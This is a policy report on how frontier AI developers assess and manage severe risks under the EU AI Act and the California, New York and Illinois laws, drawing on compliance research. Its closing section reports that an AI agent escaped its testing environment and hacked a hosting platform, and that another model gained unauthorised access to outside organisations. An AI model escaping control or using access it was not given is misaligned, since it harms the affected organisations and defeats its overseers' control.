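# Conformity assessment of frontier AI developers under mandatory regulation

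## What conformity assessment is and which laws require it of frontier AI developers

Conformity assessment means showing that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. Manufacturers have long done it for lifts, toys and medical devices, either alone or with an outside laboratory or certifier. Governments now expect a version of it from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 already require these companies to assess and manage severe risks from their models, such as help with making biological weapons or the loss of human control over an AI system. Laws in New York and Illinois add similar duties from January 2027. All four laws leave most of the assessment to the developers, who decide whether their own models are safe enough to release, often against criteria they wrote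 themselves. It therefore matters whether the assessment affects those decisions.

The usual vocabulary comes from the international standard ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020). Its definitions are broad enough to cover the assessment of a product, process, claim, person or organisation against detailed or general requirements. An assessment can also show that the requirements are not met. The standard expressly leaves out the concept of compliance. An assessment therefore shows only whether something meets the stated requirements, and even a flawless one proves little if those requirements are weak.

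### Who assesses, and in what order

ISO/IEC classify assessments by the assessor's relation to the object being assessed. In first-party assessment, or self-assessment, the organisation that provides the object assesses it. In second-party assessment, the assessor has an interest in using the object, as when a supermarket inspects a supplier's cannery. ISO/IEC also include in this category regulators who implement product legislation in the interest of consumers and the public. In third-party assessment, the assessor is a body that is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the object.

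Whether an assessment is first-party depends on who controls it. An outside consultant who conducts internal audits on a firm's behalf and under its control is still performing a first-party activity. By the same reasoning, a testing company that an AI developer hires and directs contributes to the developer's self-assessment, even if the developer calls it external. ISO/IEC also distinguish independence (freedom from another organisation's control or authority) from impartiality (objectivity about the outcome), so an assessor could be independent without being impartial.

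Whoever does it, the work passes through the same stages:

- **Selection.** The assessor chooses what to examine, and collects samples or data.
- **Determination.** The assessor establishes the object's characteristics by testing, inspection or audit.
- **Review and attestation.** Someone considers whether the selection and determination were suitable and adequate, decides whether they demonstrate that the object meets the requirements, and issues a statement if they do. A provider's own statement is a declaration; a third party's is a certification.
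- **Surveillance.** The assessor repeats the activities at intervals so that the statement stays valid.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), a draft standard on designing assessment schemes, follows this order. Certifiers use "evaluation" to mean selection and determination together, according to the European Union Agency for Railways' glossary entry *Evaluation*, but AI developers generally use it to mean testing a model.

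An electric kettle shows how the stages work when no outsider takes part. Under the EU's Low Voltage Directive of 2014, the manufacturer follows a procedure called "internal production control". It compiles a technical file with design drawings, a risk analysis and a list of the standards it applied. It then tests the kettle, for example for insulation and surface temperature, and compares the results with the directive's safety objectives. If it is satisfied that the kettle meets them, it signs an EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark. It must also control production so that every kettle matches the design in the file, and keep the file for ten years in case a national authority asks for it. No official or outside laboratory has to examine the kettle before it goes on sale, but authorities can later take one off the shelf, test it and order a recall.

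This degree of trust is possible because the hazards of a kettle are well known and European harmonised standards set out how to test for them. A product that meets those standards is legally presumed to conform, and an inspector can repeat the tests to check the manufacturer's declaration. Frontier developers had no equivalent standard when their EU duties began in August 2025.

### Article 43 and Article 55 of the AI Act

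Article 43 of the AI Act sets out a formal procedure called "conformity assessment", which applies to high-risk AI systems rather than to frontier models as such. High-risk systems are those used for sensitive purposes that the Act lists, such as recruitment, credit scoring and marking exams, and those that serve as safety components in certain regulated products.

For most of the listed uses, the provider follows the internal control procedure in Annex VI, which resembles the kettle maker's. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets them too, and checks that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system after sale are consistent with that documentation. It then draws up an EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark. Some biometric systems need a notified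 body, an outside assessor that a member state has designated. AI inside regulated products goes through the procedure for those products.

A general-purpose model, one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, falls under a separate chapter of the Act. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* gives the reason for the carve-out: such AI is more of a service and does not fit the mould of product law. Article 53 binds every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. They must:

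- evaluate the model with protocols that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- track, document and report serious incidents;
- maintain adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

None of this leads to a CE mark or an EU declaration of conformity, and no notified body takes part. Providers of these models carry out conformity assessment in ISO/IEC's broad sense, but not the specific procedure that the Act calls conformity assessment. A company may have to do both, for instance if it trains a model with systemic risk and also sells a recruitment tool built on it.

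A provider that follows harmonised standards would be presumed to comply with Article 55. Until those standards exist, providers can rely on the Code of Practice, a voluntary code of July 2025 whose chapter on safety and security sets out how to assess and manage systemic risk. A provider that does neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, reproduces the Commission's guidelines on what this involves. The provider is expected to explain how its own measures ensure compliance, for example through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's. It may also face more requests for information and for access to evaluate the model, because the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, will know less about how it works.

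Kodama and Chen name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories. The Commission's August 2025 list also included Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI, IBM, Cohere, Aleph Alpha and some smaller firms, and it showed that xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign. It has the same duties under Articles 53 and 55 as the other companies but has to prove in a different way that it meets them.

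### The state laws beside the EU rules

The American laws define harm more narrowly. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The Illinois General Assembly enacted the same thresholds of harm.

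SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes its approach to ten topics. These include the thresholds for judging whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations it applies, the security of its model weights (the trained model's numerical parameters), and the risks from using its models inside the company. The statute doesn't list tests or specify how strict the framework must be, and the developer chooses its own thresholds. Once it has published them, it must follow them, and as Kodama and Chen point out, it can be fined for breaking its own framework.

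New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) follow the same template as California's SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes SB 315 as closely tracking the definitions and thresholds of SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. Kodama and Chen note that New York requires more detailed frameworks than California and incident reports within 72 hours instead of 15 days. Illinois departs furthest from the template, because SB 315 is the first US law to require annual compliance audits of large frontier developers by independent third parties, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

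| | EU AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Which developers** | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk on the EU market; presumption above 10^25 training operations | Developers of models above 10^26 training operations; fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Thresholds close to SB 53's | Thresholds close to SB 53's |
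| **What they must write** | Technical documentation, information for downstream firms, copyright policy; Code signatories also write a safety framework | Safety framework on ten topics, with a review every year | Safety framework, in more detail than in California | Safety framework |
| **What they must test** | The model, with state-of-the-art protocols and adversarial testing | Catastrophic risk, by the thresholds and methods in their own framework | Catastrophic risk, under their own framework | Catastrophic risk, under their own framework |
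| **What they must publish** | Summary of training content | Framework; transparency report with each new or substantially modified model | Framework; transparency reports | Framework; transparency reports |
| **What they must report** | Serious incidents, to the AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Critical safety incidents and summaries of internal-use risk assessments, to the Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents, to the state | Critical safety incidents, to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General; internal-use summaries, to the agency |
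| **Who checks** | AI Office, with power to demand information and evaluate models; Code signatories also use outside evaluators, with exceptions | Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports; Attorney General enforces; no compulsory audit | An office in the Department of Financial Services; no compulsory audit | State authorities; annual independent audit of large developers |
| **From when** | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |

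Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers to evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, regardless of their internal policies. In the three states, the content of the duty to test depends on what the developer wrote in its framework. The EU rules also require more disclosure to the regulator than the state laws do, but less to the public.

The public sees only part of the assessment. Under SB 53, every frontier developer must publish basic facts with a new model: its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes much the same list in SB 315. Under both laws, a developer can put all of this in the system card, the technical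 report it publishes with a model. SB 53 lets a developer redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it describes and justifies the redaction and keeps the full version for five years. A reader can learn from a summary that an assessment took place and how it came out, but it is much harder to tell whether the assessment was good.

No federal statute had displaced the state laws by the start of December 2026. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported on 2 December that states were still legislating without a comprehensive federal law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists other means the Trump administration has tried, including a December 2025 executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, a March 2026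 legislative framework, and a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, argues that the administration has no power to override state law in this way. The state statutes remain in place during this dispute.

Congress could still limit what states may require. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July. One clause would bar states from adding their own requirements for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, which make up most of what the three state laws cover. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would instead make the bill's requirements a minimum, so that more protective state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau,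 Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. The Illinois audit requirement would probably survive under Trahan's version, though someone would have to decide what "more protective" means. In California, the Office of Emergency Services may already designate a federal law or guidance document with equivalent or stricter incident reporting requirements, and a developer can then satisfy that part of SB 53 by following it.

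The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to comply with the strictest common standard wherever their customers are. If they do, the Illinois audit could become a national practice, though no developer has to undergo it before 2028.

### Why legislators left the work to developers

Management-based regulation requires a firm to identify its own risks, plan how to control them, carry out the plan and keep records that someone else can examine. It differs from rules that prescribe a measure, such as a guard on a particular saw, or a result, such as emissions below a certain level. In food safety, for example, a processor works out where contamination could enter its plant and monitors those points. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 are largely management-based, and they also require firms to publish information. Article 55 is largely management-based too, but it goes further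 by requiring evaluation and letting the firm choose only the methods.

The case for regulating this way rests on developers' expertise and the speed of technical change. Developers know their models better than any official does, and they employ many of the people who could design a test for a dangerous capability. A technical rule that fits this year's models may miss what matters about next year's. The California legislature touched on both points in the findings of SB 53, citing the need to "leverage industry expertise" and describing the frontier as "rapidly evolving". To keep up with that change, it ordered a yearly review of the statute's main definitions. EU legislators also expected change. They allowed the Commission to amend the compute threshold without a new act of parliament and directed the AI Office to encourage revision of codes of practice as standards emerge.

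The findings also give a more practical reason. The legislature observed that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public, so it made the existing practice compulsory. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international measures up to June 2026, fits this account in reporting that the most pro-regulatory bills failed to gain traction, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Following industry practice probably made the laws easier to pass and to obey. It also lets a developer meet much of what they require by carrying on as before, so the existence of a framework is poor evidence that the law changed anything.

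Proponents of the Californian approach call it "trust but verify", a phrase that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) used for the ethos behind its principles. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, argues that policymakers face an evidence dilemma, because acting too early may entrench ineffective rules and waiting may expose society to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. The state trusts companies, which hold much of the relevant technical knowledge, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies can then verify the companies' claims about the risks and how well their practices work. On this view, the law is a first step that will inform later and perhaps stricter policy.

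John Bailey reaches a similar conclusion about all three states in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He thinks legislators were right to begin with compulsory disclosure, because detailed technical rules would lag behind the technology. Critics of SB 53 have mostly objected that it is too strict. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports their view that its requirements could burden developers unduly and inhibit innovation.

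If officials know too little to write the tests, it makes sense to trust developers to write them, but officials may also know too little to tell a good assessment from a poor one. California's law gives officials incident reports, confidential summaries of risks from internal use, and disclosures by employees, and it bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It does not require a developer to let an outsider repeat or audit its tests. Ziosi and her co-authors, who favour the approach, concede that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". Illinois's statute requires outside audits from January 2028, a year after developers' other duties there begin.

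## Substantive, grudging and symbolic compliance

If outsiders can't easily tell a good assessment from a poor one, a developer has some freedom in how seriously it takes the work. In substantive compliance, the assessment changes decisions and reduces the risk the law addresses. A developer that complies grudgingly does what the law demands, but no more than enforcement requires. In symbolic compliance, the developer writes documents and creates offices that signal compliance, while the people who train and release models carry on as before. A company can comply both grudgingly and substantively, because "grudging" describes a motive and the other two terms describe effects.

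### Structures that exist for legitimacy

The theory of symbolic compliance goes back to Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). *Institutionalized Organizations* proposed that organisations often adopt departments, rules and procedures because society considers them proper. For example, a company may need a safety department to avoid looking negligent to courts, insurers and investors, whether or not the department prevents accidents. Meyer and Rowan called such structures "myths" because people take their value for granted without checking the results. Earlier theorists had assumed that organisations create these structures to help coordinate complicated work, but field researchers kept finding organisations where staff broke the rules and managers did not carry out decisions.

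One of their examples resembles risk assessment. Firms commission economic analyses that perhaps nobody reads, understands or believes. The analyses still reassure investors, and if a plan fails, managers can use them to show that they acted prudently. A frontier developer could use a long risk assessment in the same way.

Structures of this kind can get in the way of the work, because general rules often suit particular cases badly and strict inspection would put the mismatch on record. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations cope by decoupling, leaving a gap between formal policy and daily practice. Managers delegate to professionals without looking closely at what they do. They keep goals vague, or count activity instead of results, as when a hospital records treatments and ignores cure rates. Accreditors and government agencies often go along with this and accept credentials at face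 value. None of this requires anyone to lie, and most participants assume that their colleagues are competent and honest. Meyer and Rowan thought that this confidence might even bring out people's best efforts. They took no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society worse overall.

Meyer and Rowan expected more decoupling where outsiders have trouble judging the output. Customers and governments can reject a car after inspecting it much more easily than they can discredit a high-school graduate. Meyer and Rowan grouped research and development units with schools. A frontier developer probably resembles both the car maker and the school. Its customers soon find out whether a new model writes good code, and they can switch to a competitor's. The quality of its biosecurity assessment may stay unclear for years, and if no attack happens, nobody will know whether the assessment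 deserves any credit. One would therefore expect the same company to control its product tightly and its safety work more loosely, though this is only an inference from a theory. Their article offers illustrations, many of them from schools and hospitals, and six propositions for others to test. It helps to show where decoupling in AI companies is likely, but not how common it is.

### Vague laws and two kinds of decoupling

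Lauren Edelman applied this reasoning to law in a 1992 article, *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures*. The US Civil Rights Act prohibited discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* explains in its summary of the article that the Act did not clearly define discrimination, so organisations had to work out what the word meant and how to measure their compliance. Edelman used a survey of 346 organisations to trace when they created visible signs of compliance, such as equal-opportunity offices and anti-discrimination rules. In her account, organisations respond this way when a law's terms are ambiguous, it stresses procedure over results, and enforcement is weak. An employer can then show good faith by setting up an equal-opportunity office, which it can design to hardly interfere with hiring.

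The frontier AI laws share at least the ambiguity and the emphasis on procedure of the anti-discrimination laws Edelman studied. Nobody has yet settled what "state of the art" means in Article 55, and SB 53 lets developers choose their own risk thresholds. Edelman's data show that organisations respond to vague law by building structures, many of which courts later accepted as evidence of compliance. The data do not show how much discrimination continued behind those structures, so they cannot establish whether a developer's safety office is a façade. Unlike the organisations Edelman studied, the major developers had safety frameworks before the laws were passed.

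Researchers long used "decoupling" to mean that an organisation did not follow its own policy. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, reviewed this work and distinguished two forms:

- **Policy–practice decoupling**, or symbolic adoption: the organisation has a policy and does not carry it out.
- **Means–ends decoupling**, or symbolic implementation: the organisation carries out the policy, but the policy does little for its purpose.

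Bromley and Powell argued that demands for accountability and transparency push organisations to align practice with policy, and expected this to make means–ends decoupling more common.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test, before every major release, whether the model can help someone make biological weapons. Policy–practice decoupling occurs if the team skips the test because the launch date is close. Means–ends decoupling occurs if the team always runs the test, but it consists of textbook questions that reveal little about whether a novice could make anything in a laboratory.

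An auditor who compares the company's conduct with its framework will notice if the company skipped a test, but may well pass a test that is useless. Enforcement under SB 53 has the same weakness, because California has much weaker grounds to act against a developer that faithfully follows an ineffective framework. The AI Office is better placed because it can object that a useless test falls short of the state of the art. Bromley and Powell drew their categories from research on other kinds of organisation, so their review cannot show which form of decoupling is more common among AI developers. But the American laws clearly do more to discourage policy–practice decoupling than the other form.

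### Why companies comply as they do

Decoupling policy from practice can be deliberate or unintended. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations and found that firms under identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where responses arose locally, without coordination across the firm, some were intentional and others emerged without a plan. In an AI company, one team might weaken a test to protect a launch date, while another might skip a step because nobody told it that the framework had changed. A regulator therefore can't infer bad faith from a gap between policy and practice. The interviews concerned pressure from stakeholders in general, so they don't show which explanation is more common among AI developers under a safety law.

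Doreen McBarnet, who studied tax avoidance and company accounts, paid more attention to deliberate responses. In *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (2001), she distinguished four ways of reacting to a tax bill. Some people pay willingly (committed compliance). Others complain but pay (capitulative compliance, which is close to grudging compliance). Some hide the money and do not comply. People who can afford good lawyers can also use creative compliance, arranging their affairs to satisfy the letter of the law while defeating its purpose.

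Some British financial firms, for example, paid part of their employees' salaries in shares, on which no national insurance contributions were due. When the government extended the charge to commodities traded on a recognised exchange, the firms switched to fine wine. Large companies avoided accounting rules in a similar way. British company law defined a subsidiary as a company that the parent owned more than half the equity of, or whose board composition it controlled. A parent could therefore control a company and keep its debts out of the group's accounts by owning exactly half the shares, appointing half the directors and giving those directors two votes for every one on the other side.

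Legislators replaced this definition with a broader one based on actual control, and refused to elaborate on it. Companies responded by forming 50–50 joint ventures and claiming that neither partner had control. McBarnet concluded that better drafting alone cannot end creative compliance, because the practice also depends on people seeing the law as "a material to be worked on".

The frontier AI laws contain fewer precise rules to exploit than tax law does, but a developer could still interpret "substantially modified" so narrowly that a long series of small updates never triggers a new transparency report. McBarnet's research, based on interviews with lawyers, accountants and regulators, shows that well-known companies routinely used legal devices of this kind. It is less clear whether AI developers will do the same, because a tax device saves a known sum of money, while avoiding an assessment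 might save a few weeks before a launch, at some risk to the company's reputation.

*Defiance in Taxation and Governance* (Braithwaite, 2009) describes five "motivational postures" that people adopt towards an authority: commitment, capitulation, resistance, disengagement and game playing. Resisters object to how the authority uses its power, and fairer treatment may persuade them to cooperate. Disengaged people and game players are harder to influence because they care little for the authority's approval. Game playing overlaps with McBarnet's creative compliance. Much of Braithwaite's evidence comes from surveys of individual taxpayers. The postures probably describe groups inside a company better than the company as a whole, since an AI developer's policy staff may be committed while its product managers resist and its lawyers play games.

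### Attitude and results in 14 pulp mills

*Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance* (Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton, 2003) reports measures of both attitude and results, which are needed to find out whether one affects the other. It covers pulp and paper mills in British Columbia, Washington, Georgia, Australia and New Zealand. The researchers chose mills with similar technology, visited each one and interviewed its environmental managers. In most cases they also spoke to others, such as regulators, activists or head-office staff. The same project produced the book *Shades of Green* (2003).

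They then judged each mill's management style by how actively managers looked for environmental information, how they responded to regulators and neighbours, and how far they had built pollution control into daily routines. They developed these measures before analysing the pollution data, so that a clean record would not make managers seem more committed than they were. The scale had five types, from least to most committed: environmental laggards; reluctant compliers, who did what they had to; committed compliers, who accepted their legal duties; environmental strategists, who looked for improvements that were also profitable; and true believers.

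The sample contained no true laggard and only one full reluctant complier. The table gives average discharges in 1998–99 for that mill and for the other types. Biological oxygen demand is a standard measure of organic pollution in water. The spill figures cover only the seven American mills with data.

| Management style | Biological oxygen demand (kg a day) | Suspended solids (kg a day) | Chemical spills a year |
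|---|---|---|---|
| True believer | 1,288 | 4,510 | 0 |
| Environmental strategist | 2,304 | 3,439 | 1.5 |
| Committed complier | 3,607 | 6,155 | 3.5 |
| Reluctant complier | 4,726 | 7,212 | 3 |

Management style predicted pollution much better than jurisdiction or company size, with a correlation of 0.76 with biological oxygen demand. Mills in the same state differed as much as mills in different jurisdictions, and the reputedly tougher American style of enforcement did not produce cleaner mills on average. Local pressure seemed to account for some of the variation. Under the same state and federal laws, one of the cleaner mills was in the middle of a city with active environmental groups, while the reluctant complier was the main employer in a small, remote town.

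Yet Kagan and colleagues credited regulation with most of the improvement over time. British Columbia's mills cut biological oxygen demand per ton of pulp by 91% between 1990 and 1999, and across the industry the largest reductions came from expensive equipment that companies installed in response to actual or expected rules. The reluctant complier also generally met its permit terms and cut its pollution steeply over the decades, because wastewater treatment works regardless of the owner's attitude toward the law.

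Some of the safeguards an AI developer must maintain, such as access controls on model weights, are like a mill's wastewater plant in that they work even if executives resent paying for them. But the search for unknown dangerous capabilities depends on how hard the testers try, so attitude may matter more in AI evaluation than it did in the mills.

The comparison has other limits. Fourteen mills are too few to separate the causes statistically, and companies with higher profits in the early 1990s tended to have more ambitious management styles later, so earlier profits may explain part of the pattern. The discharge figures for the reluctant complier are partly an estimate, because the mill also used an older, dirtier process. Companies with the worst attitudes may also refuse to let researchers in. Above all, mills must monitor and report their discharges in kilograms, but no one has a comparable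 unit for the risk a frontier model poses.

### Motive and effect as separate questions

At the mills, better attitudes usually went with less pollution, but not always. Mills classed as strategists discharged fewer suspended solids than true believers, and committed compliers averaged slightly more spills than the reluctant mill. The grid below separates motive from effect for a frontier developer, using four invented examples.

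| | Compliance reduces the risk | Compliance does not reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Committed developer** | Testers find that a new model can guide a novice through a difficult step in growing a pathogen. Executives postpone the launch for six weeks, until a new safeguard passes the same test. | Staff give every model a long biology exam and publish all the scores. The exam covers textbook knowledge, and nobody notices that the model has become good at rescuing failed experiments. |
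| **Grudging developer** | Executives think the law is a nuisance, but to avoid a fine they keep the framework's promise that two people must approve any copying of model weights. A thief with one stolen password gets nowhere. | A junior employee puts the new model's name on last year's risk report after executives have fixed the launch date. Nobody with the power to delay the launch reads it. |

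The committed developer with the poor exam may be the hardest of the four for a regulator to identify. Its staff answer questions openly, its records are complete, and its published report may be longer than any competitor's. It does not intend to deceive, but its compliance work does not achieve its purpose, a problem known as means–ends decoupling. An inspector who looks for signs of sincerity would probably rate it above the grudging developer that protected its weights.

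Motive still helps to predict what a company will do in situations the rules do not cover. A grudging developer protects its model weights because its framework requires a measure that happens to work and it expects to be fined if it does not comply. If a new danger appears that the framework does not mention, its staff have little reason to look for it. A committed developer might look, and might also replace a poor test once someone points out the fault.

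### How symbolic structures can become real

A gap between policy and practice can also close, which researchers call recoupling. Meyer and Rowan had already hinted at one way this could happen when they observed that people who publicly support a structure also commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes.

Tim Hallett described a more forceful version in *The Myth Incarnate* (2010), a two-year observational study of an American urban elementary school. The school had accepted accountability in principle, but its teachers had long run their classrooms largely as they liked. A new principal then took the policy literally and began to monitor their work closely. Teaching practice moved closer to the policy, but the teachers, who had lost the routines they relied on, became distressed and fought back. One manager with enough authority can evidently put a dormant policy into practice.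 In an AI company, that manager might be a new head of safety with the power to stop a launch. But Hallett studied a single school and focused on the turmoil, so his work is not evidence that recoupling makes a policy achieve its purpose.

*From Ritual to Reality* (Tilcsik, 2010) describes how symbolic compliance slowly became substantive at a government agency in a post-communist country. The agency had formally adopted a rule-based method of allocating money, but its managers kept using their own discretion. To keep up appearances, they recruited staff with suitable training. The recruits believed in the official method and put it into practice as they gained influence. AI developers may likewise find that the people they hire to write safety frameworks believe in what they write. Those people may not gain influence, however, and studies of compliance staff are more direct evidence on that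 question than one agency's history. Safety researchers can also resign and join a competitor, which would leave the framework to colleagues who care less about it.

*CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), by Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen, argues that a company's statements about its social responsibility can improve its conduct even if they go well beyond what it currently does. Employees and critics can quote the statements back at managers, who then have to close the gap or explain it. The argument is theoretical and does not establish how often talk leads to action. SB 53's duty to follow a published framework adds legal force to this pressure, but it may also discourage ambitious commitments. A company that risks a fine for missing a demanding target has good reason to publish a modest one, which it can meet without changing anything.

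## Deciding what is covered and writing the safety framework

A developer has to decide which models its framework covers before deciding how demanding the framework should be, because a model outside the scope gets no assessment under the law. The statutes define part of the scope numerically and leave the rest to the developer's judgement.

### Counting compute

These laws determine what they cover mainly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Compute is a crude proxy for danger, but a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and California's threshold is ten times higher.

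Under SB 53, the total includes operations from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. Suppose a company spends 7 × 10^25 operations on the first run and 2 × 10^25 on each of two rounds of reinforcement learning. After the first round the total is 9 × 10^25, below the Californian threshold of 10^26. After the second it is 1.1 × 10^26, and the model is covered, even if the company does not consider it a new model. The company therefore needs a running total for each model, and someone who checks it before approving more training.

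Recital 111 of the AI Act also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning examples that one model generates to train another. SB 53 does not mention synthetic data, so a developer that trains a small model on a large model's output may calculate different compute totals under the two laws.

The EU threshold creates only a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, but can argue that the model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. California's statute allows neither adjustment, so it does not cover a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, however capable the model is.

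A developer can still apply its own procedures to such a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to meet SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice, applies only to models that the two laws cover. The document notes that the company's older Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds.

### When an update needs a new assessment

Developers keep changing models after release. SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" version but does not define the phrase. In the EU, signatories of the Code must update their report on a model when they have reasonable grounds to think that the case for accepting its risks no longer holds. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that the provider itself decides which changes are material.

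OpenAI gives three examples of such changes: further training that materially alters a model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident. It also promises to consider every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It will not consider an update necessary if capabilities have not materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. The last exception makes sense when the new model arrives on time and replaces the old one, but if the launch is delayed, the older model stays in use with an outdated report.

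Small updates can add up to a substantial change. If a company updates a model every month, and each update raises the model's score on a test of laboratory skills by two percentage points, no single update looks substantial, but after a year the score has risen by 24 points. A developer can catch this by comparing each version with the last one it assessed in full, instead of with last month's. It could also name changes that always trigger a new assessment, such as giving the model access to the internet or a new set of tools.

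### Internal use before release

A developer's own staff often use a model before any customer does. Kwon and Casper explain that this stage deserves attention because employees may work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let these models read and change private code and launch training runs, none of which a customer's chatbot can do. Users, journalists and independent researchers sometimes notice faults in a released model, but they can't see an internal one.

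Kwon and Casper compared the EU rules, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, and found three gaps, one of which is uncertain scope. The California and New York laws explicitly address internal use, but they attach some duties to models that a company uses "extensively". Neither law defines the word, so one company might apply it to a model that fifty engineers use every day, and another only to a model that half the staff rely on. Under the federal bill, the regulator could not enforce anything until the developer released the system.

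The second gap is timing, because engineers can change an internal model continuously, with no launch date to prompt a new assessment. California and New York require quarterly summaries of internal-use risks, but no rule specifies which changes a developer must disclose between summaries. The third gap is information, because officials learn that an internal system exists only if the developer tells them. In California, they receive summaries of the system's risks without the underlying test data. New York's registration requirement identifies developers but not their internal systems.

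Kwon and Casper analysed legal texts as they stood in January 2026, before Illinois passed its law and before the AI Office could enforce the EU rules. They identify ways for developers to leave internal systems out, but do not measure how many developers have done so.

OpenAI's framework covers the models it releases to outsiders. It covers internal models only in some cases, and only for the risk that a model gets around human oversight. SB 53 requires the framework to address catastrophic risk from internal use more broadly, and mentions the circumvention of oversight as one example. OpenAI's wording appears to leave out the risk that an employee uses an unrestricted model to plan a cyberattack. The framework does describe staff screening and monitoring for insider threats elsewhere, so the omission may matter less in practice than the wording suggests.

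### Whether the AI Act covers a model still in testing

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) describes both incidents. The AI Office has since requested information about them. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the incidents have raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

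Lawyers who think the EU AI Act doesn't cover unreleased models cite the research exemption in Article 2(8), under which the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on models before they go on the market or into service. The definition of a general-purpose model also supports their reading. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* quotes Article 3(63), which excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The Commission can't easily reply that a company building a commercial product is not doing research, because Recital 25 extends the exclusion to product-oriented testing.

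The Commission accepts part of this argument. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes an unnamed official as saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official gave Hugging Face as an example. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has defended the Act more broadly, saying that its rules cover the life cycle of models, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

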